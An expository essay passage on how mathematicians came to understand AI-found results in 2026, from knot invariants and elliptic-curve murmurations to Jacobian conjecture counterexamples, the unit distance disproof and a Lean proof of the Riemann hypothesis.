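This held in several large collections of knots, but it is false. Repeatedly adding full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction eventually produces a counterexample. Each twist changes the slope by about 9 but changes 2*σ* by only about 8, so the gap grows by about 1. The volume stays below a fixed bound however many twists are added, so the gap eventually becomes too big for the conjecture to hold.

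The corrected inequality, which they proved, is

|2*σ* − slope| ≤ *c* × volume ÷ inj³.

Here inj is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space away from the cusp contains a very short closed path that you can't shrink to a point. Twisting the strands many times creates such a path, a loop around the twisted strands, so the right-hand side now grows too.

*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls this perhaps the most impressive machine-learning result on knots so far. The network narrowed a dozen quantities down to three. People then defined the slope, made a wrong conjecture, refuted it and proved a correct one. They also learned which knots fit the relationship poorly, and the twisting argument gives a good idea of why.

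### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. For each prime *p*, you can count the solutions for which both sides leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *p* is 5, there are seven: one each for *x* = 0, 1 and 4, and two each for *x* = 2 and 3. For most primes, the number *aₚ* is *p* minus this count, so here *a*₅ = −2. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions you need to generate all the others. Its conductor is a whole number that measures how complicated the curve is.

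In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov were trying to understand why simple machine-learning programs could predict a curve's rank from its *aₚ* values. They took thousands of curves with conductors in a fixed range, grouped them by rank, and plotted each group's average *aₚ* for each prime.

The average values of *aₚ* for curves of rank 0 and rank 1 rose and fell in opposite waves, crossing repeatedly. This was unexpected because mathematicians had known since Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's computations that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, and therefore lower values of *aₚ*, so the rank 1 average should have stayed below the rank 0 average. The values for a single curve look random, and averaging usually smooths such variation away. Mathematicians had been compiling tables of elliptic curves for decades, but nobody seems to have had a reason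 to average different curves at the same prime. The discoverers called the waves murmurations, after the shapes made by flocks of starlings.

If you double the conductors, the same wave shape appears at primes twice as large, so the pattern depends on the ratio of the prime to the conductor. In *Variations on murmurations*, Martin (2025) writes that Andrew Sutherland's extensive computations made the patterns clearer and showed that they also occur in other families of objects.

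Nina Zubrilina then proved that murmurations exist for a large class of modular forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. In the simplest case, her formula includes a term with √(4*y* − *r*²) for each whole number *r* from 1 up to 2√*y*. Here *y* is the prime divided by the form's level, which is the counterpart of the conductor. New terms therefore start at *y* = 1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on, and each one bends the graph. For these forms, people can now explain a good deal about where the waves come from.

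This doesn't fully explain the original plot. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but only a small minority of modular forms come from elliptic curves. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that the proofs rely on trace formulas, which give averages over a whole family of forms and don't isolate that minority. In *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), Alex Cowan wrote that the elliptic curves that started the subject remained "mysterious", and that there wasn't even a heuristic prediction for the original experiment. Cowan derived murmurations for curves sorted by height, which measures the size of the numbers in their equations, but the argument depends on other unproved conjectures.

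*Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (September 2026) cites papers on murmurations in at least four families, along with the discoverers' own account of how they used AI. Four years after the first plot, mathematicians seem to understand murmurations better in several related families than in the one where they were first found.

### AlphaEvolve and 593 spheres

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, an automatic test scores their output, and the model then tries to improve the best programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says the system was designed mainly for problems where the goal is to construct a complicated object with good quantitative properties. The researchers tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it for several.

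The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In the plane it is six, as you can see with coins. Nobody knows the number in 11 dimensions, but in 2025 AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record.

The construction is a list of 593 points, each with 11 whole-number coordinates. To check it, you find the greatest distance from the origin to any of the points, then confirm that no two points are closer together than that. There are 175,528 pairs, which is easy for a computer. Two balls that touch the central one fit without overlapping exactly when the angle between them is at least 60°. With six coins, the angle between neighbours is exactly 60°. The check guarantees an angle of at least 60° because, in the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, the side between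 the points is at least as long as either of the other two.

It's easy to see why the test works, but the test doesn't explain why 593 balls fit. Mikhail Ganzhinov found the previous record by using a group of symmetries to move a few starting points around. If one pair of points in such an arrangement is far enough apart, so is every pair the symmetries produce from it, which gives some insight into why the balls fit. Nobody seems to have given a comparable reason for AlphaEvolve's list.

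People can learn more when the output has a form they can generalise. Another of the problems was to find small Nikodym sets in a finite grid where arithmetic wraps around. For every point in the grid, a Nikodym set contains all the other points of some line through that point. Tao, one of the researchers on the project, took ideas from AlphaEvolve's constructions, simplified them by hand and published a better construction with a proof. The machine's examples were the start of an explanation because they suggested a method that works in grids of many sizes.

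### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns equally many, each given by a polynomial in the inputs. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) can be undone by the one that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian determinant, which you calculate from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near a point. In this example it is always 1. You can undo a map near any point where the determinant isn't zero.

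The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. Ott-Heinrich Keller raised the question in 1939, though Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces it to Ludwig Kraus in 1884.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Claude had worked on the problem during that day's World Cup final and found a counterexample, which sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

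*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

You can check by hand that different inputs give the same output. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since everything else vanishes. Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, so

*F*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

*F*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

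*F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

If you change the signs of *x* and *y*, *F*₁ stays the same and the other two components only change sign. Those two are 0 here, so (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

The determinant of the matrix of derivatives is −2 everywhere. When *x* = 0, the rows are (∗, 8*y*, 1), (∗, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is −2 whatever the starred entries are. For other values of *x* the algebra is longer, but a computer can do it almost instantly. By 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had checked the example in Isabelle, a proof assistant (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

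The check does not explain why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao points out that 1329 other coefficients of the determinant all vanish, although a polynomial of the map's degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients. He says this looks like a "massive miracle". Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that anyone could check the example, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, 2026).

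### From a miracle to a reason

On 20 July, a day after the announcement, Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, which he had also found using AI. Tao published a more elementary version the next day.

The idea is to take a cubic polynomial with one root marked and forget the mark. A typical cubic has three roots, so three marked cubics map to the same unmarked one, and you can only undo the map locally. If you change the cubic slightly, its roots move slightly, and you can still tell which one was marked. This fails when the marked root equals another root, so those cases have to be left out.

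The three points above are an example. In the notation of Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui (2026), in *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps*, the output (*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃) stands for the cubic

*u*₃*t*³ − 2*t*² + *u*₂*t* − 2*u*₁.

For (−1/4, 0, 0), the cubic is −2*t*² + 1/2. Its roots are −1/2 and 1/2, and the third counts as infinite because there is no *t*³ term. Each root corresponds to one of the three inputs. For a finite root, *x* is 2 divided by the slope of the cubic there. The slopes at −1/2 and 1/2 are 2 and −2, which gives *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, as in the check. The infinite root gives the input with *x* = 0.

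The cubic explains how the map can be inverted near every point but not as a whole. When two of its roots approach each other, the slope at each approaches zero, so *x* grows without limit and the two corresponding inputs go to infinity. If they met at a point instead, the determinant there would have to be zero.

It remains to explain why the marked cubics form an ordinary three-dimensional space, as a counterexample requires. Tao writes each one as a linear factor with coefficients *a* and *b*, multiplied by a quadratic with coefficients *c*, *d* and *e*. These have to satisfy

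*ad* + *bc* = 1 and *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1.

If *a* isn't zero, you can choose *b* and *c* freely, and the equations determine *d* and *e*. If *a* is zero, the equations become *bc* = 1 and *b*²*c* = 1, so *b* and *c* are both 1, and *d* and *e* are free. Each value of *a* therefore gives a plane of solutions, and Tao shows by calculation that the planes fit together properly. He admitted on his blog, What's new, that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this step.

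Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, supplied a reason in August without using AI. The target of the map is a flat slice through the space of all cubics, and Tao had found that only one of three kinds of slice works. Van Dobben de Bruyn proved a general theorem about when removing surfaces from a larger space leaves ordinary space. It implies that the slice has to come from a plane that is tangent to the curve of cubics with a triple root but doesn't follow that curve too closely. The result that Tao could only verify is now a case of a theorem that holds in every dimension from two up.

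*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) develops a picture due to David Speyer. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so a tangent line that slides along the parabola sweeps over that point twice. The sweep folds along the parabola, and the construction pushes the fold out to infinity. Gao calls this "a loophole the Jacobian hypothesis never excluded". Mathematicians already knew that any counterexample would have to lose points to infinity, but they didn't know how to build one. Now there are counterexamples in every dimension above two, and they can send as many inputs as you like to the same output. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

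Roytburg also reports Buzzard's view that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, comes close to this standard. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and he didn't see how the AI had found the map. He started with *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as the third formula, made the simplest choice he could at each step, and arrived at essentially the same map using only elementary algebra. But he chose that starting point after looking at Claude's example. He had assumed that an even simpler starting point was too much to hope for, and later found that it works too. Knowing that a counterexample existed probably made him much more willing to look for an easy one.

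The example has also led to other results. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT disproved this related conjecture with a four-variable example after learning that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and that Claude then found an example with three variables. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) cites a counterexample to another related conjecture, the Hessian conjecture. Because AI systems did some of this work, these results are weaker evidence than van Dobben de Bruyn's theorem or van den Essen's derivation that people understood the first counterexample.

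### Which results people managed to explain

A short result is easier to explain, but length can't be all that matters. The Jacobian map fits on three lines, so hundreds of people could start experimenting with it the same evening, while AlphaEvolve's arrangement of balls has 6523 coordinates. But the number 7825 from the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is shorter than either, and ten years later it still has no explanation. The Jacobian map also had parts that people could examine separately. Its third formula has a factor of *x*, changing two signs has a simple effect, and a typical output comes from three inputs, which is a reason to think of cubics.

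The knot network's output was even shorter, amounting to three names from a list. The names were useful because the researchers had chosen inputs that already meant something to geometers. If they had trained the network on the raw coordinates of points along each knot, learning which coordinates mattered would probably have told them very little.

The visible regularity in murmurations gave people something definite to prove. It appears in both elliptic curves and modular forms, but the first proofs were for modular forms, where trace formulas were available. The other explanations also used existing theory, with hyperbolic geometry for the knots and the geometry of cubics and tangent lines for the Jacobian map. A machine's discovery is probably much easier to explain when it belongs to a subject people already understand well.

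Attention is another possible reason for the differences. The Jacobian conjecture was famous, and experts dropped other work to study the counterexample with help from AI systems. Far fewer people have reason to study 593 points in 11 dimensions. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of attention from that of the results themselves. AlphaEvolve's 67 problems would make a better sample, although its researchers picked problems that suited it. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the improved constructions have an explanation.

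## Expert readings of AI proofs written in prose

Unlike Claude's Jacobian map and AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres, many of the AI results of 2026 came with an argument, written in ordinary mathematical prose that a specialist can at least try to read. Experts have learned a lot from a few of these proofs but have barely begun to study most of them.

### How many pairs can be one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

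You can do better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. For example, 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so you can travel a distance of √65 from one grid point to another by going 8 across and 1 up, or 7 across and 4 down, and so on, in 16 ways altogether. In a large grid, nearly every point has 16 others at this distance, which makes about 8*n* pairs.

The 16 ways come from the complex numbers that Avigad uses to explain sums of two squares. In these numbers, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 as (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of each gives numbers like (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Including 17, another prime of this kind, doubles the number of ways to 32. But every new prime makes the distance longer, so you need a bigger grid. The number of neighbours grows without limit as *n* increases, but more slowly than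 any fixed power of *n*, even *n*<sup>0.01</sup>.

Erdős conjectured that for every positive *ε*, a set of *n* points in the plane has fewer than *n* to the power 1 + *ε* pairs at distance 1, once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that for some fixed positive *ε* there are arbitrarily large sets with at least that many pairs. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof and comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

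### The disproof

Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, the numbers *a* + *bi*, whereas the model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems.

Among the numbers *a* + *bi*, the prime 101 has one pair of mirror-image factors, 10 + *i* and 10 − *i*. Dividing the first by the second gives (99 + 20*i*)/101, which has size 1 because 99² + 20² = 101². Adding this number to any point in the plane moves the point by exactly one unit, so to get many unit distances, you want many numbers of size 1.

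Adding the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 gives a larger system in which 101 splits into 32 pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2³² combinations, or about four billion. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number in the system, but you can sort the combinations into groups so that any two in the same group do lead to one. The number of groups is called the class number. At least one group must contain at least the average number of combinations, so the class number limits how many you lose.

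Larger systems can have enormous class numbers, and their numbers can be thinly spread, which loses more pairs. The proof avoids this problem by using a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich. You can keep enlarging certain systems forever while the loss at each step stays below a fixed limit and 101 keeps splitting as much as possible. Using high powers of the factors then makes the gain at each step bigger than the loss.

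A number in a large system has several versions, which you get by changing the signs of roots. For example, 1 + √5 also has the version 1 − √5. To get points in the plane, you take all the numbers with a certain denominator whose versions are all within some distance of a fixed centre, and mark one version of each. In the systems the model chose, a number with size 1 in one version has size 1 in all of them. So if you add such a number to a point that isn't too near the edge, you get another point of the set, one unit away.

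Suppose each step multiplies the number of points by 1000 and the number of neighbours of a typical point by 2. After ten steps you have 10³⁰ points with about 1000 neighbours each, and 1000 is 10³⁰ to the power 0.1. The same power works after twenty steps or a hundred, so the number of neighbours is about a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős thought couldn't happen.

The real power, *ε*, is much smaller than 0.1, at about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof. With *ε* that small, *n* to the power *ε* doesn't reach 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could have found this construction by drawing pictures.

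### What the experts learned from it

Experts who read the proof quickly learned a good deal from it. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct, then spent much of the following weekend thinking about variations. The model had used many primes and carefully balanced their number against the losses. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, since number theorists already knew how to build systems in which infinitely many primes keep splitting.

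Sawin also explained why people had missed the idea. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and use more and more primes in it. Sawin shows that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system you pick, so there is no sign that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of systems, but had kept their size bounded. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found this "very scary" because it often doesn't work and is hard to think through.

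Understanding a proof should also help people predict where its method fails. Sawin did this for two related problems, and knowing only that the conjecture was false wouldn't have been enough. The first problem is to find how few different distances *n* points can have. If you try the same construction there, a prime like 101 contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/101 to the gain, instead of 2 or more, while the losses are about as large as before. Sawin found a similar obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions.

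Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught anyone something new about discrete geometry. The proof shows that deep number theory matters to such problems more than people suspected. But it doesn't supply new geometric tools, which proving the conjecture would probably have required.

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. The first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him. Sawin suggested another, which would be to try larger and larger number systems but keep the primes small. Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short. If he's right, that helps explain why experts could understand the proof so easily, since they already knew most of it.

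It also means the answer alone was unusually useful here. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one a month earlier. But most people thought the conjecture was true, and nobody had a reason to bring those experts together.

This was a favourable case, though. The complete argument takes only a few pages for a reader with some graduate number theory, and Victor Wang suspects that people would have been less willing to check a longer one. People had also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition, so the text wasn't purely a machine's work. Even so, Wood complains that it didn't properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas.

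People also quickly simplified a later proof. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether *n* switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2*ⁿ* attempts. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows exponentially with *n* for every method, and the refutation gives a method for which it doesn't. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. That suggests they understood the argument well enough to rework it, although a simpler proof isn't always more explanatory. Leaving out routine detail saves the reader time, while leaving out an unnecessary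 idea, as Sawin did, also shows which ideas matter.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, from September, was much harder to read. It describes a fluid whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Gamburd presumes that people can read its 166 pages of text, but fears that AI will soon produce proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

Readers could start from the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years building similar solutions by hand for the simpler equations of an ideal fluid. The machine assembled its strategy from their program. The two mathematicians get the infinite speed by repeating one gluing step infinitely many times, an idea that people can grasp without the details. Readers still have to find out for themselves which of the text's 166 pages go beyond that idea.

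The Lean proof is of limited help in checking the prose, because Lean doesn't compare the two. Even when a theorem is certain, the accompanying text could contain a mistake or describe a somewhat different argument from the one Lean checked. A reader who wants to use an idea from the text still has to check the passage it comes from.

Other proofs on the same subject are easier to follow. On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how well people had digested them. The first was a proof about ideal fluids by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, which Tao calls human-readable. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations was second, and the Riemann proof was last. All three relied heavily on AI, so AI use can't explain the order. The first proof's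 human authors had written it for people to read.

### 372 results in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI put the number at 372 and said that a single AI agent had produced almost every result from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, also counted 372 problems, covered by 722 papers, three of which OpenAI soon withdrew.

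The model attempted about 4000 problems and made progress on 372, or roughly one in eleven. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

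ChatGPT Pro took about three hours of thinking time for the average result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A specialist could easily need longer to read one of the papers. Nine mathematicians worked on the write-up of the unit distance proof, and at that rate the October release would need more than 3000 mathematicians.

The papers were also harder to read than they had to be. The number theorist Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls them "atrociously written" despite "some tremendous ideas", and objects that they don't properly credit earlier work. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, and should at least say which steps are new and which are well known. Huiberts finds the proofs "fiendishly hard to parse" and thinks the papers "actively set back the state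 of the literature".

The complaint about credit is partly about understanding. When a step in a proof comes from an earlier paper, a citation lets the reader look up the original, see what the step was for and find out what else it can do. Without one, the reader may spend a week on the step and mistake it for the new idea.

Huiberts also argues that experts would soon have found similar results with or without AI. Some people had already found results using ChatGPT and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published its own versions. If this happened often, the release may have replaced good explanations with bad ones, since people have less reason to write up a result that someone else has announced. But nobody had found the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in eighty years, and nobody seems to have worked out how many of the 372 problems were more like that one.

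Some mathematicians decided to improve the papers themselves. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite anyone from students to professors to help rewrite them and complete their citations, and ask for volunteers to review the revisions in each area of mathematics. OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases, and said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. Rewriting a proof so that others can follow it is also a good way to learn it, so a student who rewrites one of these papers may learn more from it than its readers do. But volunteers will probably choose the interesting papers first, and the dullest may never be rewritten.

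Calegari is less worried about the subject as a whole. The release made "barely a dent" on the central problems of the Langlands program, a set of deep conjectures that connect number theory with other areas. Calegari adds that even solving them all wouldn't have solved number theory, just as the periodic table didn't solve chemistry.

### The result that everyone wanted to read

Experts soon read the most famous paper in the October release, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function that the Riemann hypothesis is about. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts of these zeros lie between 0 and 1, and the paper proves that none is above 7/8. Since they are symmetric about 1/2, none is below 1/8 either. This result, a version of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, implies that the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. When *x*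 is 10⁴⁰, that power is 10³⁵, while the square root of *x*, which appears in the bound from the full hypothesis, is 10²⁰.

Number theorists had already learned something from the quasi-Riemann proof when the Riemann proof superseded it six weeks later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that experts had unpacked this proof, as they had not done with other recent AI proofs. They had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but found that it didn't. Alexander Dunn described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of its techniques came from work by Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who were both among the people trying to understand it.

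Readers took less than two weeks to understand the 199-page paper, partly because it was famous and partly because they had invented some of the ideas it used. The unit distance proof also combined existing ideas in a new way. Neither case shows how long it would take to understand an AI proof built on new concepts. Some papers in the release also depend on others. The one on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, is 62 pages long but relies on two other papers released the same day.

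On 19 October Tao posted a sketch of a proof that Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros, extremely close to 1, of functions closely related to the zeta function. Number theorists had been trying to rule them out for decades. The quasi-Riemann paper also rules them out, since it covers these related functions, but Tao treats the sketch's argument as separate.

The next day Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, suggested a way to compare the new proofs, using an old problem about factorisation. Among the ordinary whole numbers, you can factor 6 into primes only as 2 × 3. If you allow √−5, 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), so factorisation is no longer unique. Gauss knew nine values of *d* for which the number system built from √−*d* has unique factorisation, the largest being 163, and believed there were no others. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved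 that there is at most one more, but their argument gave no limit on how large it could be. Kurt Heegner showed in 1952 that there isn't a tenth.

A large tenth value of *d* would produce a Siegel zero whose distance from 1 is roughly 1/√*d*. If a proof shows that every such zero is at least 1/8 away from 1, for example, *d* can't be very large. To find the exact limit on *d*, you have to track every constant in the proof. Tao thinks this is tedious for people but ideal for AI, and proposes doing it for each of the new proofs and write-ups. Earlier methods by Dorian Goldfeld and Joseph Oesterlé had lowered the limit to *e*⁵⁵, or about 8 × 10²³. If a new limit is low enough for a computer to check the remaining cases, people will have a new solution to Gauss's problem. They could also learn which arrangement of the ideas is strongest, and why.

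In the challenge, AI does the tedious calculations and people interpret the results. That seems sensible, though anyone who has the AI do every calculation may end up with a table of limits but no better understanding of the proofs.

### Can AI write the explanation?

This reading and rewriting might be unnecessary if AI systems could explain their own proofs. Explaining a proof looks easier than finding one, so it seems strange that a system could find a proof that experts had missed for eighty years but couldn't explain it to them. A system that finds long proofs must have some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones. If it can describe how it does this, an explanation should be available almost as soon as the proof is.

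This argument is plausible, but being able to do something is different from being able to explain it. Ramanujan had a wonderful sense of which formulas were true but couldn't always pass it on. A system might also find a proof by trying very many approaches, without being able to explain why one of them worked.

Experts could check how the model arrived at the unit distance proof because they saw its chain of thought, the text it produced while working on the problem. Arul Shankar noted that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and went through many ideas quickly before it reached the crucial one. The chain of thought includes the idea that the huge degree of certain number systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". A person could have reasoned the same way, and this passage tells a reader more about where the proof came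 from than the finished paper would. But OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results.

There is better evidence that AI systems can write acceptable proofs. For the second batch of the First Proof project, which Tao describes, mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems attempted them, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the results for correctness and quality of exposition. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

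Seven is the combined total for the four systems, so each system may have done worse. A text can also satisfy a referee without teaching a reader how to find similar proofs. Still, the conditions were controlled, and the referees judged whole papers on unfamiliar problems. The bad writing in the October release is therefore probably due more to how OpenAI produced those papers than to a limit on what AI can write.

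Tao warned that smooth prose can hide which steps of a proof were hard, leaving a text "easy to read and hard to learn from". AI-written proofs also often lack the overview that readers need to decide whether the argument is worth their time.

This may not have to continue. You could ask a system to mark the hard steps and describe the approaches that failed. Since it has learned from many papers by people, it may well be able to predict where a person would get stuck. But Tao's evidence is largely his own experience, and only a study of actual readers would show how much such signs of difficulty help.

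Readers seem to want something close to what Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, calls a motivated explanation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, defines this as work that mainly answers the question "how would you think of that?". It introduces a definition only once the reader has seen the problem the definition solves, whereas a proof often starts with definitions. It can also start with a natural idea that is wrong and then repair it, which a proof can't do because every statement in it has to be correct. It should also show why the theorem is the right one to ask about.

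In his comments on the unit distance proof, Sawin starts with Erdős's grid, tries the obvious generalisation and shows that it gains nothing. A reader can then see why someone might keep the primes small and enlarge the number system instead. In the formal version of the proof, the same idea appears as a condition in a lemma, with no sign that it was the hard part.

Sanderson wants mathematicians to give motivated explanations the kind of credit they have given new proofs. Explanations are harder to judge than proofs, and he accepts that there will "never be Lean for motivated explanations". But he proposes a practical check: whether it is clear where each new idea came from. An AI system can try to write an explanation that passes this check, and people can tell it which steps still seem to come from nowhere.

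The reader's verdict isn't completely reliable, because a plausible story about where an idea came from can make readers feel that they could have found it when they couldn't have. Sawin's account partly avoids this problem, because it also led to a prediction about distinct distances that others can check.

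## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis: from 17 million lines to an explanation

OpenAI's October papers were hard to read, but Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper. When he announced it on 20 November, he released only the Lean code and a four-page note sketching where the ideas had come from. By early December people had a written proof of about 700 pages and could describe its main idea in a few paragraphs. AI systems did much of the work of getting from the code to that proof and explanation.

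### The release and the certificate

Alpöge was open about how much of the proof he hadn't yet mastered. He had found the general approach by combining two ideas in a much simpler setting, but said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he was not an expert in some of the theory involved. He also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. He thought it would be wrong to publish anything so unreadable, and promised to write a proper paper later.

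The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after checking four things:

1. The statement is correct. It is Mathlib's own, which experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got identical export files.
3. The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem.
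4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted the exported proof, a plain data file that malicious code hidden in the original couldn't affect.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes and that the fastest checker checked it in just over three minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check its own proof. This is less of a concern because anyone can run the checkers again.

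But as Buzzard remarked, nobody yet knew why the theorem was true.

### How long the proof is

Reported lengths for the proof vary widely, mostly because people counted different things. The release has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Figures of about 15 million lines for the same code probably leave out blank lines.

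The 250,000-page figure is for the prose version that Alpöge kept back. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news article, estimated that a readable version would take fewer than 1300 pages by scaling that figure down in proportion to a later, shorter Lean proof. The best figure now comes from an actual text, Liu (2026), *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which is about 700 pages long. It proves more than the original hypothesis because, like Alpöge's code, it also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but have a repeating pattern of coefficients, as in 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ….

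### Why an upper bound on a sum over primes is enough

The zeta function is the sum of 1/*nˢ* over all whole numbers *n*. Euler noticed that it is also a product with one factor for each prime, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a website that Claude wrote at Dunn's request, illustrates this. The product is why the function's zeros carry information about primes.

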